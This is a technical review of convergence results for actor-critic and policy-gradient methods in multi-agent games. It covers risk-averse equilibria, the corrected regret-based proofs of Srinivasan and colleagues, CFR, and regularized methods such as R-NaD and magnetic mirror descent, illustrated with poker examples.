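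Suppose a joint action gives agent 1 a reward of 3 and agent 2 a reward of −5. On its own, agent 1's critic would learn a value of 3, although the agents' average reward is −1. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to prevent this. Each agent updates its critic from its own temporal-difference error, then replaces the critic's weights with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' weights. Repeated averaging spreads information about rewards through the network, so both critics approach −1. Each actor then compares the value of its action with the average value of its alternatives, holding the other agents' actions fixed, and adjusts only its own policy.

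The critics have to estimate values for joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state, so sharing parameters is necessary in practice. Zhang and colleagues proved convergence for linear critics and actors that update more slowly than the critics. As in Konda and Tsitsiklis's theorem, the actors converge at best to a stationary point, here of the average reward across the network, and the critics' approximation error can shift that point. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2019) notes that such convergence results are restricted to linear approximation.

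Mean field methods handle very large populations by replacing the other agents with a distribution over their states. In *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control*, Fouque, Laurière and Zhang (2025) show that how fast the estimated distribution changes relative to the critic can determine which solution the agents learn. If the distribution changes slowly, each agent treats the population as fixed and learning approaches a Nash equilibrium. If it changes quickly, the learned policy reflects its own effect on the population and learning approaches the cooperative optimum. They first prove convergence for idealized deterministic updates and then extend the results to sampled ones.

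### Why general-sum games are harder

In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs can have any relation to each other. Two groups of researchers showed in papers published in 2009 that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with one state, two players and known payoffs. Every problem in the class PPAD has a solution, but the standard way to find it is to follow a path that may be exponentially long. Few computer scientists expect a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in this class.

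A weaker target is a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random device recommends an action to each player and no player would gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation. In a one-state game, the empirical distribution of joint play approaches the set of these equilibria whenever every player's average regret goes to zero. In discounted Markov games, however, even a coarse correlated equilibrium is intractable to compute if it must be stationary.

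Research has therefore moved towards policies that can also depend on time or past play. For example, *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) studies how quickly learning can reach this weaker target. Such policies can need more memory as the game gets longer, and the players need a shared source of randomness to carry them out.

Learning with several agents is difficult partly because a small error in one agent's value estimates can cause a large change in another's equilibrium value. Suppose player 1 chooses between Up, worth 1.001, and Down, worth 1. Player 2 receives 10 if player 1 chooses Up and 0 otherwise. If player 1's critic underestimates Up by 0.002, player 1 switches to Down, and player 2's value falls from 10 to 0. A discount factor close to 1 cannot offset this amplification, so value updates based on Nash equilibria are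 not contractions in general.

A separate obstacle arises when agents learn without using the other players' payoffs. Sayin and colleagues cite a well-known result that no such learning rule, called uncoupled, can converge to a Nash equilibrium in every class of general-sum games.

These results do not rule out slow convergence when players see each other's rewards. In *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014) state a convergence theorem for tabular learners of this kind. It covers any finite discounted game in which every joint policy keeps visiting all states. They treat the search for an equilibrium as a minimization problem. Steepest descent can stop at local minima that are not equilibria, so they designed a different update direction for the actor.

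The theorem, at least as printed, fails in matching pennies. Each actor's update depends on the derivative of an objective that sums all the players' payoffs. In matching pennies these payoffs always sum to zero, so with correct critics the derivative is zero for every pair of policies. The actors therefore never leave their starting point, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

### Changing the target

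Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, obtain global convergence by replacing the Nash equilibrium with a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE). An RQE builds caution and some randomness into each player's objective. Player $i$ imagines an adversary who replaces the opponent's real policy $\pi_j$ with a less favourable one, $p_i$. The player then chooses its own policy $\pi_i$ to minimize

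$$\max_{p_i}\Big\{-\pi_i^\top R_i\,p_i-\frac1{\tau_i}D(p_i,\pi_j)\Big\}+\epsilon_i\,\nu(\pi_i).$$

Here $R_i$ is the player's payoff matrix and $D$ measures how far the imagined policy is from the real one. A larger $\tau_i$ lets the adversary move farther from the real policy, which makes the player more cautious. The function $\nu$ penalizes nearly deterministic policies, and $\epsilon_i$ sets the strength of the penalty. In an RQE, no player can reduce this objective by changing only its own policy.

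In Zhang and Mazumdar's inspection game, one player earns 3 for complying, 5 for cheating without an audit and 0 for cheating with one. If the probability of an audit is 40%, cheating also earns 3 on average. Suppose $\tau=1$ and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The imagined adversary then raises the probability of an audit to 99%, and cheating is worth only 0.91, including the adversary's penalty. A cautious player therefore complies.

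The adversaries also make the equilibrium easier to find. We can treat them as two extra players, each with the opposite cost to the player who imagines it. The payoff terms in a player's gradient and in its adversary's gradient can make the policies rotate, as in matching pennies. But these terms cancel in the calculation of whether the updates pull any two sets of policies closer together. Only the penalties remain, and they provide the inward pull. If $D$ is the KL divergence and $\nu$ is the log barrier $-\sum_a\log\pi(a)$, this pull is strong enough whenever

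$$16\,\epsilon_1\epsilon_2\tau_1\tau_2>1.$$

The RQE is then unique and changes smoothly with the payoffs in every game. However, it cannot be brought arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, because that would require all four parameters to approach zero, which violates the condition. Players who act with almost no randomness must be extremely risk-averse, and players who are almost risk-neutral must act very randomly.

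### A faster actor and a slower critic

In a Markov game, the critics' values in each state define a one-shot game of this kind. The ideal critic update adds the reward to $\gamma$ times the RQE value of the next state, and the proof requires this update to be a contraction.

Smoothness alone does not guarantee that. If player 1 chose between Up and Down with a softmax of temperature 1, the critic's error of 0.002 would change player 2's value by about 0.005 instead of 10. This is still 2.5 times the error, so the discount factor $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.4 for the error to shrink. Zhang and Mazumdar likewise assume that $\gamma$ is below a threshold set by the penalties and other constants. Their earlier method, in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025), had a similar limit and also had to compute an RQE at every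 update.

The new method avoids that computation by giving the actors and adversaries larger steps than the critics, as single-agent critic-actor methods do. The actors stay close to the RQE of the current one-shot games, while the critics move slowly towards the values that these policies produce. The usual order, with faster critics, would not work in this proof because a policy-gradient step does not guarantee progress when other players are learning. The proof relies instead on the contraction of the critics' update.

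With a constant critic step size $\alpha$ and a sufficiently larger actor step size, the theorem states that in every state

$$\mathbb E\,\|z_t-z^*\|^2\le D_3\Big(1-\frac{(1-\gamma_0)\,d\,\alpha}{2}\Big)^t+D_4\,\alpha.$$

Here $z_t$ contains the current policies of the players and their adversaries, and $z^*$ contains their equilibrium policies. The number $\gamma_0<1$ is the contraction factor, and $d$ is a lower bound on how often each state and action occurs during training. The first term vanishes with training, while the second remains. Halving $\alpha$ halves the remaining error but roughly doubles the training time. The guarantee covers the final policy when training begins from the standard start, with uniform policies and zero values.

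The theorem covers two-player games with finitely many states and actions, with tabular actors and critics. It assumes that every joint policy keeps visiting all states and that the sampling policies try every action. Each player's update uses the opponent's current policy, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but unrealistic against a real opponent. Zhang and Mazumdar say the result needs no additional structure in the game, although the limit on $\gamma$ is a real restriction. They leave linear function approximation, learning without the opponent's policy and games with imperfect information to future work.

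Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) extend this type of equilibrium to large or continuous state spaces in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, but their algorithm is not an actor-critic method. It uses deliberately optimistic value estimates and computes an approximate equilibrium of each one-shot game. Its regret after $K$ episodes grows as $\sqrt K$, plus a term proportional to $K$ that comes from errors in computing risks and equilibria. More episodes therefore reduce the average regret only to the level of those errors.

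The table compares the main results for learners who all see the state.

| Result | Game | What each agent observes besides the state | Representation | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayin and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum | Both actions, own payoff | Tables | Nash equilibrium, in beliefs |
| *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* | Two-player zero-sum, or any number of agents with the same reward | Own action and reward | Tables | Approximate Nash equilibrium |
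| Zhang and colleagues | Cooperation over a network | All actions, own reward, neighbours' critic weights | Linear critics, parametric actors | Stationary point of the average reward, up to critic error |
| Zhang and Mazumdar | Two-player general-sum, with limited $\gamma$ | Both actions, own reward, opponent's policy | Tables | RQE, up to an error set by the step size |

### The neural experiments

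Zhang and Mazumdar also tested a version with neural networks and stored experience, which the theorem does not cover. In a grid world, two agents can each cooperate or defect. Each gets a reward of 2 per step if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.5. Defecting is therefore riskier than cooperating. Over ten runs each, the risk-averse learners settled faster and more consistently than the risk-neutral ones, which in some runs never settled.

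In the second task, two agents chase a third whose policy is fixed. Over five runs, the risk-averse method earned an average of 36.7, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Two popular multiagent methods, MAPPO and MADDPG, averaged 35.5 and 30.2, with standard deviations of 4.9 and 9.5. The lead over MAPPO is small for so few runs. The two chasers also share a reward, so this task does not test learning between opponents.

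The settings also fall outside the theory. In the chasing task, $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\tau=1$ for both agents, so $16\,\epsilon_1\epsilon_2\tau_1\tau_2$ is 0.0064, but the theory requires more than 1. In the grid world the product is 16, but the experiment paired the KL divergence with an entropy penalty instead of the log barrier. With that combination, the inward pull can fail when a policy gives some action a very low probability, however large the product is. The more stable training suggests that mild caution can help in practice, but it is not evidence that these networks converge to an RQE.

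## Does ordinary actor-critic converge in games with hidden information?

There is no known proof that ordinary actor-critic converges in games with hidden information, even for two players in a zero-sum game who store everything in tables. "Ordinary" means that each player runs its own actor-critic and follows its own policy gradient, without access to the other players' policies. In 2018 Srinivasan and colleagues published two theorems that seemed to prove convergence in the tabular case. They later corrected a mistake in both proofs, and the weakened theorems no longer imply convergence.

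The attempted proofs reduce actor-critic to counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a tabular algorithm whose average policy does approach equilibrium in games with hidden information. The two methods use nearly the same numbers but weight them differently.

### Splitting the probability of reaching a decision

Let $\eta(h)$ be the probability that play follows the history $h$. It is a product of the probabilities of all the deals and moves in $h$, so we can split it into two factors:

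$$\eta(h)=\eta_i(h)\,\eta_{-i}(h).$$

The factor $\eta_i(h)$ contains player $i$'s own moves, and $\eta_{-i}(h)$ contains everything that chance and the opponents do. These are called reach probabilities.

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker holds the queen, passes with probability 0.2 and then faces a bet. Player 2 always bets after a pass when holding the jack or the king. Two histories are possible, one for each card player 2 may hold. Each deal has probability 1/6, so $\eta_{-i}$ is 1/6 and $\eta_i$ is 0.2 for both histories.

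The two values of $\eta_i$ are equal because of perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they have seen or done. All histories in an information state $s$ therefore contain the same moves by player $i$, so we can write $\eta_i(s)$ for their shared value. Let $B(s)$ be the sum of $\eta_{-i}(h)$ over the histories in $s$, which is the probability of reaching $s$ if player $i$ always chooses the moves that lead there. In the example, $B(s)$ is 1/3.

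The counterfactual value of an action is

$$v^c(s,a)=\sum_{h\in s}\eta_{-i}(h)\,u_i(h,a),$$

where $u_i(h,a)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff if it takes $a$ after $h$ and everyone then follows their current policies. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so its counterfactual value is $2/6-2/6=0$. Folding always loses 1 chip, so its counterfactual value is −1/3. If player 1 calls half the time, the information state has a counterfactual value of −1/6. The immediate counterfactual regret of an action, $r(s,a)$, is the action's counterfactual value minus that of the state. For calling it is 1/6.

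### Advantages are rescaled regrets

An ordinary critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the average payoff of an action given that play has reached $s$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each history given $s$ is

$$P(h|s)=\frac{\eta_i(s)\,\eta_{-i}(h)}{\sum_{h'\in s}\eta_i(s)\,\eta_{-i}(h')}=\frac{\eta_{-i}(h)}{B(s)}.$$

Perfect recall lets the player's own factor cancel. Averaging the payoffs with these probabilities gives $Q(s,a)=v^c(s,a)/B(s)$, and subtracting the value of the state gives the central identity of the 2018 paper:

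$$A(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{B(s)}.$$

In the example, calling is worth 0 and the state is worth −0.5, so the advantage of calling is 0.5. The identity gives the same answer, $(1/6)/(1/3) = 0.5$. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) also relates ordinary and counterfactual values through the opponents' reach probability.

The two kinds of value can differ greatly even with perfect recall, when an agent never visits the same information state twice in an episode. In Kuhn poker, for example, $B(s)$ is at most 1/3, because a player receives any particular card only a third of the time. Peter Jin and colleagues had earlier suggested that the two values are about equal if an agent rarely revisits an information state within an episode.

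### How CFR uses the regrets

Each round of CFR has three steps:

1. Go through the whole game tree with the current policies and compute every counterfactual value.
2. Add each action's immediate counterfactual regret to a running total in a table.
3. At each information state, choose actions in proportion to their totals, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, choose uniformly.

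The third step is called regret matching. If the totals are 3 for calling and 1 for folding, the player calls 75% of the time in the next round.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information states. The performance difference lemma from the tabular proofs helps explain why. Let $\pi'$ be any fixed policy for player $i$. In round $k$, switching to $\pi'$ would reach $s$ with probability $\eta_i^{\pi'}(s)B^k(s)$ and collect the advantages there. Since $B^k(s)A^k(s,a)=r^k(s,a)$, the total gain over $K$ rounds is

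$$\sum_s\eta_i^{\pi'}(s)\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\sum_{k=1}^{K}r^k(s,a).$$

The weight $\eta_i^{\pi'}(s)$ depends only on the fixed policy, so it is the same in every round. So if the total regret for every action grows more slowly than $K$, the average gain from switching to any fixed policy goes to zero. This argument requires the regrets from different rounds to count equally in the inner sum.

Newer versions of CFR have stronger guarantees. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves that total regret can stay bounded by a constant, and that the best policy so far converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. These results hold if the game has an equilibrium in which each player's own moves reach every one of their information states with positive probability. Kuhn poker meets this condition, since every equilibrium with $\alpha<1/3$ qualifies. *IR-PRM+ with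 Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) obtains such guarantees by predicting the next round's values differently. In general-sum games, CFR leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

An actor-critic version would be useful in practice because it can learn from the payoffs of the hands it plays. Basic CFR visits the entire game tree in every round. Sampled versions avoid this but divide by the probability of what they sampled. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that the resulting high variance makes neural networks hard to train, especially in long games.

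### Three update rules

Srinivasan and colleagues proposed three actor updates. In all of them the critic estimates action values from complete returns, which avoids the problems of bootstrapping on partial observations. The estimated advantage is $A(s,a)=Q_w(s,a)-\sum_b\pi_\theta(b|s)Q_w(s,b)$, and $[x]^+$ denotes the larger of $x$ and 0.

| Rule | Direction of the actor update at $s$ |
|---|---|
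| Q-based policy gradient (QPG) | $\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$ |
| Regret policy gradient (RPG) | $-\sum_a\nabla_\theta\,[A(s,a)]^+$ |
| Regret matching policy gradient (RMPG) | $\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,[A(s,a)]^+$ |

QPG is the ordinary policy gradient, summed over all actions instead of only the sampled one. RPG treats positive advantages as regrets and updates the policy to reduce them. RMPG draws on regret matching and leaves out actions with negative advantages. *OpenSpiel* (2019) presents a software library for learning in games that includes all three.

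The RPG update is the QPG update multiplied by the number of actions with positive advantages. For each such action, $-\nabla_\theta A(s,a)$ equals the whole QPG update, because only the second term of $A$ depends on the actor. Kuhn poker has two actions at each decision, and at most one can have a positive advantage, so RPG and QPG are identical in that game.

With two actions, an RMPG step is also a QPG step multiplied by the probability of the worse action. If a player with the king already calls 95% of the time, the worse action, folding, has a probability of 5%, so an RMPG step is a twentieth the size of a QPG step.

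None of these changes stops the players from cycling. Srinivasan and colleagues plotted RPG in matching pennies and several versions of rock-paper-scissors. The current policies circled the equilibrium, while their averages approached it.

### One learning problem per information state

The 2018 theorems concern idealized versions of the algorithm, with exact values and a table of action probabilities as the actor. The gradient with respect to one entry of that table is

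$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(s,a)}=\eta_i(s)\,v^c(s,a).$$

After each step, the algorithm replaces the probabilities at each information state with the nearest valid distribution. It runs GIGA, the gradient method that Martin Zinkevich analysed in 2003, separately at every information state.

GIGA's guarantee holds for any sequence of bounded values, even one that an adversary chooses. It therefore doesn't matter that the values at $s$ change whenever the opponent learns or the player changes its policy elsewhere. With step sizes of $1/\sqrt k$, the total regret at $s$ after $K$ rounds is at most

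$$\sqrt K+\big(\sqrt K-\tfrac12\big)|A|(\Delta r)^2,$$

where $\Delta r$ is the range of payoffs. In Kuhn poker this is about $33\sqrt K$, or an average of 0.033 chips per round after a million rounds.

The reduction requires a table because the probabilities in each local problem must be set independently. In the seven-weight actor for Kuhn poker, changing the probabilities at one decision also changes them at others, so the local guarantee no longer applies.

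### The mistake in the proofs

GIGA's guarantee applies to the values the learner receives, which include the factor $\eta_i(s)$. It therefore bounds the weighted sum $\sum_k\eta_i^k(s)\,r^k(s,a)$, whereas the CFR argument needs a bound on the unweighted sum $\sum_k r^k(s,a)$. The published proof derived the second bound from the first by dividing by the smallest weight. That would be valid if regrets were never negative, but they are often negative.

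Suppose an action's regret is +1 in a round with weight 0.1 and −0.1 in the next round with weight 1. The weighted regrets are +0.1 and −0.1, which cancel, while the unweighted regrets add up to 0.9. If this pattern repeats for 1,000 rounds, the weighted total is zero and the unweighted total is 450. Dividing the weighted total by the smallest weight still gives zero, so it does not bound the unweighted total.

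The weight changes because the player's own earlier moves change. For example, a player holding a queen might seldom pass in the rounds when calling later would have paid off, and always pass in the rounds when calling would have cost a little.

The corrected theorem is

$$R_i^K\le\frac{|S_i|}{\eta_i^{\min}}\Big(\sqrt K+\big(\sqrt K-\tfrac12\big)|A|(\Delta r)^2\Big)+O(K),$$

where $R_i^K$ is the player's total regret, $|S_i|$ is its number of information states and $\eta_i^{\min}$ is its smallest reach probability during training. The published version lacked the last term. With it, the bound says almost nothing about convergence, because payoffs are bounded and so the total regret of any policy grows at most in proportion to $K$. The average regret may stay above zero forever, and the argument that leads from vanishing regret to equilibrium never begins.

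### A stronger update has the same problem

The second theorem concerns a variant that directly improves the value of every information state, however rarely the player reaches it. This removes $\eta_i(s)$ from the update, but the learner receives ordinary action values instead of counterfactual ones. The theorem therefore bounds the sum of the advantages, $\sum_k r^k(s,a)/B^k(s)$, where the weights $1/B^k(s)$ depend on the opponent.

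Kuhn poker shows how this can go wrong. Suppose player 2 always folds the queen to a bet, while player 1 alternates between two ways of betting:

| Player 1 bets with | $B(s)$ | Advantage of calling | Counterfactual regret for not calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every jack and every king | 1/3 | +1 | +1/3 |
| Only kings | 1/6 | −1 | −1/6 |
| Sum over two rounds | | 0 | +1/6 |

Calling is profitable in the rounds when player 1 bluffs, which are also the rounds when player 2 faces a bet more often. The advantages do not reflect this difference in frequency, so they cancel, even though always calling would have earned more.

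Suppose player 2 learns with the second theorem's update, starting with a calling probability of 0.5, and player 1 doesn't bluff in the first round. The calling probability moves to 0, 0.35, 0.06 and 0.31, then settles near 0.20. Always calling would have earned about 0.067 chips more per hand, so the regret at this decision grows linearly. CFR would add up the right-hand column and learn to call.

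This example shows that the published regret bound cannot hold against every opponent, but not that the method fails in self-play, where player 1 would also be learning and would have no reason to alternate this way.

*Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) points out a further difficulty with the 2018 regret bound, which is undefined when an opponent stops making the moves that lead to $s$, because $B(s)$ is then zero.

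### Attempts at repair

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to repair the theorems with stronger properties of GIGA, which they hoped would, together with the shrinking step sizes, limit how much positive and negative regret could build up separately. *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (Kash, Sullins and Hofmann, 2019) defines two of these properties. A no-absolute-regret algorithm keeps the average regret close to zero, so the learner does neither much worse nor much better than the best fixed action. A non-negative-regret algorithm also never does better than that action.

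The attempt failed because the regrets could form a triangular wave that oscillates slowly between positive and negative values with decreasing height. The positive and negative parts cancel, but each part alone grows faster than $\sqrt K$. With unequal weights, the weighted regret can therefore be small even when the unweighted regret is large.

If the wave's height shrank to zero, the average regret would still vanish, but more slowly than the original theorem stated. But a wave of constant height would also satisfy the stronger properties. With step sizes of $1/\sqrt k$, a wave of height $a$ can take about $4a\sqrt k$ rounds to complete, and its positive part adds up to about $a^2\sqrt k$. The running total stays of order $\sqrt K$, as the properties require, while the positive regrets alone add up to about $aK/4$. Srinivasan and colleagues say they do not know how often such sequences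 occur in practice.

Changing weights do not always prevent convergence. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) controls a similar effect by limiting how quickly the policies at earlier stages change, although its target is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Other later algorithms for games with hidden information avoid the problem by changing the update.

### What the correction changed in the text

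Srinivasan and colleagues removed the promise of new convergence guarantees from the corrected paper's abstract, but it remains in the abstract on the preprint's listing page. In the main text, they changed their description of the analysis from "established guarantees for the tabular case" to "established relationships". In the published conclusion, they claimed new convergence properties for learning without a model in zero-sum games with hidden information, but in the corrected one they claim only a connection to regret minimization.

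The original claim had already shaped how others understood the paper. One conference reviewer's summary was that actor-critic "basically minimizes regret and converges to a Nash equilibrium". Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games*, credit the earlier paper with formal guarantees for tabular policy iteration in self-play, which the corrected theorems don't provide.

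The identity between advantages and regrets is unaffected, and so is the policy gradient theorem.

### The poker experiments

The 2018 experiments replaced the tables with neural networks and the exact values with samples. Srinivasan and colleagues tested two- and three-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. Two-player Leduc uses six cards in two suits and has two rounds of betting, with a shared card turned face up between them.

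They measured NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. In two-player zero-sum games, this equals exploitability as defined earlier. In two-player Kuhn poker, uniformly random play has a NashConv of 11/12 and an equilibrium has 0.

They compared the three rules with two baselines. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method whose critic estimates state values. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) trains one network to approximate a best response and another to imitate the player's average behaviour. Unlike the actor-critic methods, NFSP needs a large store of past data.

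The best settings used 128 critic updates per actor update, batches of four, and an entropy bonus weighted at 0.1. The actor's learning rate fell to zero over 20 million steps. Srinivasan and colleagues ran five random seeds and report a standard deviation in exploitability of only 0.02.

In two-player Leduc, NFSP improved faster at first, but the three new actor-critics eventually reached a similar NashConv. They all improved much faster than A2C, though RMPG seemed to level off. QPG and RPG also did better than A2C, and eventually better than NFSP, against fixed opponents that played the average policy from 500 rounds of CFR. QPG and RPG did not beat those opponents, but the opponents were nearly optimal, so no player could expect to win much against them.

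Srinivasan and colleagues also wanted to include a sampled, neural version of CFR, but could not get stable results from it. Their experiments therefore do not show how actor-critic compares with the most closely related method under the same conditions.

Walton and Lisy (2021), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, repeated the Kuhn experiments. They reached a comparable exploitability after ten million iterations but could not reproduce the learning curves. RMPG, which had done worst in the original experiments, improved relative to the other rules. Convergence depended strongly on the number of critic updates before each actor update. The low exploitability therefore seems fairly reproducible with careful tuning, but the ranking of the three rules does not.

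Farina and Sandholm also reran QPG and RPG in Kuhn and Leduc with five seeds. Their method, which has a proven regret bound of order $T^{3/4}$ with high probability, had the lowest exploitability in both games, often by a factor of two to four. It keeps a separate learner for every decision it has encountered, so the comparison does not show how well a proven method would work with a neural network.

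### What convergence in small games can show

In small games, a computer can calculate exploitability exactly, so a low value is direct evidence that the learned policies are close to equilibrium, regardless of any theoretical guarantee. The results also show that the worst-case sequences behind the $O(K)$ term did not prevent learning in these games with these settings.

The poker experiments are weaker evidence for the theorem that Srinivasan and colleagues originally claimed. Vanishing regret would make the average policy converge, but the experiments measured the actor-critics' current policy. In the researchers' own plots of matching pennies, the current policy circles the equilibrium, so something other than regret minimization probably helped it settle in poker. The entropy bonus, which the theorem does not include, is a plausible candidate because it pulls the players towards random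 play and can damp their cycles.

The shrinking learning rate also makes the curves harder to interpret. A policy stops changing when its learning rate reaches zero, whether or not it would have stayed there if learning had continued. Low exploitability at that point shows that training ended at an approximate equilibrium, but not that the equilibrium attracts nearby policies.

The games are also too small to test whether sharing parameters works when a table is impossible. Even standard two-player Leduc has only 936 information states, far fewer than the networks have parameters, so a network can learn almost every decision separately, much like a table. In limit Texas Hold'em, it would have to apply what it learned in some situations to many others it had never seen.

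## Which policy-gradient methods converge in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information?

Several modified policy-gradient methods have been proven to converge in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, but only in the tabular case. The most common modification is regularization, a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which stops the players' policies from cycling. The method closest to ordinary policy-gradient learning is Q-function based regret minimization (QFR), which learns from sampled plays of the game. Its theorem guarantees that at least one policy produced during training is close to the equilibrium of a slightly altered game.

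### How a penalty stops the circling

In matching pennies, plain gradient steps of size 0.05 moved the players about 2% farther from equilibrium each time. Now subtract $u^2/2$ from player 1's payoff and $v^2/2$ from player 2's. This is a quadratic penalty of strength 1 for departing from even odds. The gradients become $4v-u$ and $-4u-v$, so the updates are

$$u\leftarrow0.95u+0.2v,\qquad v\leftarrow0.95v-0.2u.$$

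Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $0.95^2+0.2^2=0.9425$, so the distance shrinks by about 3%. The players still circle the equilibrium, but they spiral inwards. From a distance of 0.1, they come within 0.001 of it after 156 steps.

The largest usable step size depends on the strength of the penalty. With strength $\tau$ and step size $\alpha$, each step multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\alpha\tau)^2+16\alpha^2$, so the distance shrinks only if $\alpha<2\tau/(16+\tau^2)$. This limit is about 0.118 at $\tau=1$ and about 0.012 at $\tau=0.1$. With the best step size for each penalty, the distance shrinks by about 3% per step at $\tau=1$ but only 0.03% at $\tau=0.1$, so making the penalty ten times weaker makes learning about a hundred times slower.

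The penalty causes no error here because the equilibrium is even odds. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) plots a version in which player 1 wins 10 instead of 1 when both coins show tails. In equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 11/13, or about 0.846. A quadratic penalty of strength 1 pulls them towards even odds, and they settle at 0.818 and 0.871. The exploitability there is 0.106, and more training does not reduce it.

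Weakening the penalty reduces this bias. At strength 0.1 the exploitability is 0.011, but learning is much slower. The alternative is to keep the strength at 1 and move the reference. Once the players have settled at 0.818 and 0.871, those probabilities become the new reference and the players solve the penalized game again. The exploitability falls to 0.023 after the second round and 0.003 after the third. Each reference is closer to equilibrium than the last, and a penalty centred on the equilibrium causes no bias.

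### Regularized Nash dynamics

Perolat and colleagues first analysed a learner without a penalty. At each information state, the learner adds up the counterfactual values of its actions and, in the most common version, plays a softmax of the totals. Assuming continuous time, exact values and an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability, they showed that the players' strategies keep returning close to where they started. The circling in matching pennies therefore also occurs in games with several moves and hidden cards.

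They then changed the rewards. Whenever a player takes action $a$ in information state $s$, it pays its opponent

$$\tau\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)},$$

where $\mu$ is the reference policy. If the reference gives an action probability 0.5 and the player now gives it 0.9, taking it costs $0.59\tau$. If the player gives it only 0.1, the payment is negative and the player receives $1.61\tau$. On average a player loses by departing from the reference, and the game remains zero-sum because one player's payment is the other's income.

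With these reward adjustments, the current policy approaches the only equilibrium of the altered game. Its distance from that equilibrium, a weighted sum of KL divergences over the game tree, shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\zeta\tau t}$. Here $\zeta$ is a lower bound on the probability that chance and the opponent lead to any given information state during training. In a long game $\zeta$ can be tiny, which makes the guaranteed rate very slow. A second version of the adjustment removes $\zeta$ from the rate by dividing by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to the current history. This division is difficult for a learner that has to estimate everything from samples.

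Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) grew out of this analysis and uses a moving reference. It starts from a uniform policy, solves the altered game, makes the solution the new reference and repeats. Perolat and colleagues proved that the solutions converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game if every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Kuhn poker fails this condition because players never call a bet with the jack in any equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues conjecture that the condition is unnecessary. The theorem also uses the version of the payment that includes the division, and it assumes that the players solve every altered game exactly.

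Perolat and colleagues also suggest that the current policies in Srinivasan and colleagues' poker experiments may have settled because of the entropy bonus, which acts as a penalty for deviating from a uniform reference policy.

### Magnetic mirror descent

R-NaD changes the rewards. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, put the penalty into the actor's update instead. Their method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), calls the reference policy $\rho$ a magnet. With step size $\alpha$ and action values $q_t$, the new policy is

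$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\Big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\tau}\,e^{\alpha q_t(a)}\Big]^{1/(1+\alpha\tau)}.$$

The three factors keep the policy near its current value, draw it towards the magnet and favour actions with high values. For example, suppose calling is worth 2 and folding −1 to the player with a king. If $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are both 1 and the magnet is uniform, the probability of calling rises from 50% to 82%, then to 90%, and levels off at 95%.

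When both players use a uniform magnet, the fixed point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player maximizes its payoff plus $\tau$ times the entropy of its policy. If each player makes only one decision, the equilibrium's exploitability is at most $\tau(\log|A_1|+\log|A_2|)$, or about $1.4\tau$ when both players have two actions. The bound holds because a player who deviates cannot gain more payoff than the entropy bonus it gives up.

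For games with several moves, the theorem concerns policies in sequence form. This is a table that lists, for every action, the product of the player's own probabilities for that action and all the player's earlier moves leading to it. If player 1 passes with a queen 20% of the time and then calls half the time, the entry for calling is 0.1. In this form, the expected payoff is linear in each player's entries. Sokota and colleagues proved that, for any step size $\alpha$ up to $\tau/L^2$, every step multiplies a bound on the distance from equilibrium by $1/(1+\alpha\tau)$. Here $L$ measures how strongly one player's policy affects the other's gradient. If $L=1$ and $\alpha$ is as large as allowed, the bound shrinks by 1% per step at $\tau=0.1$ and by 0.01% at $\tau=0.01$. As in matching pennies, making the penalty ten times weaker slows the bound's convergence about a hundredfold.

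MMD's guarantee applies to the last policy, but it requires exact gradients computed from the whole game tree. It also doesn't cover the version that reinforcement learning would use, which updates the policy at each information state using that state's action values. In experiments with tables and exact values, that version converged in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a small Liar's Dice and a small Dark Hex. Variants with a shrinking penalty or a trailing magnet approached Nash equilibria about as fast as CFR or faster, though CFR+, a variant of CFR, did best. In Leduc, MMD needed fewer than 1,000 iterations to reach an exploitability of 0.08, compared with 200,000 for Perolat and colleagues' method.

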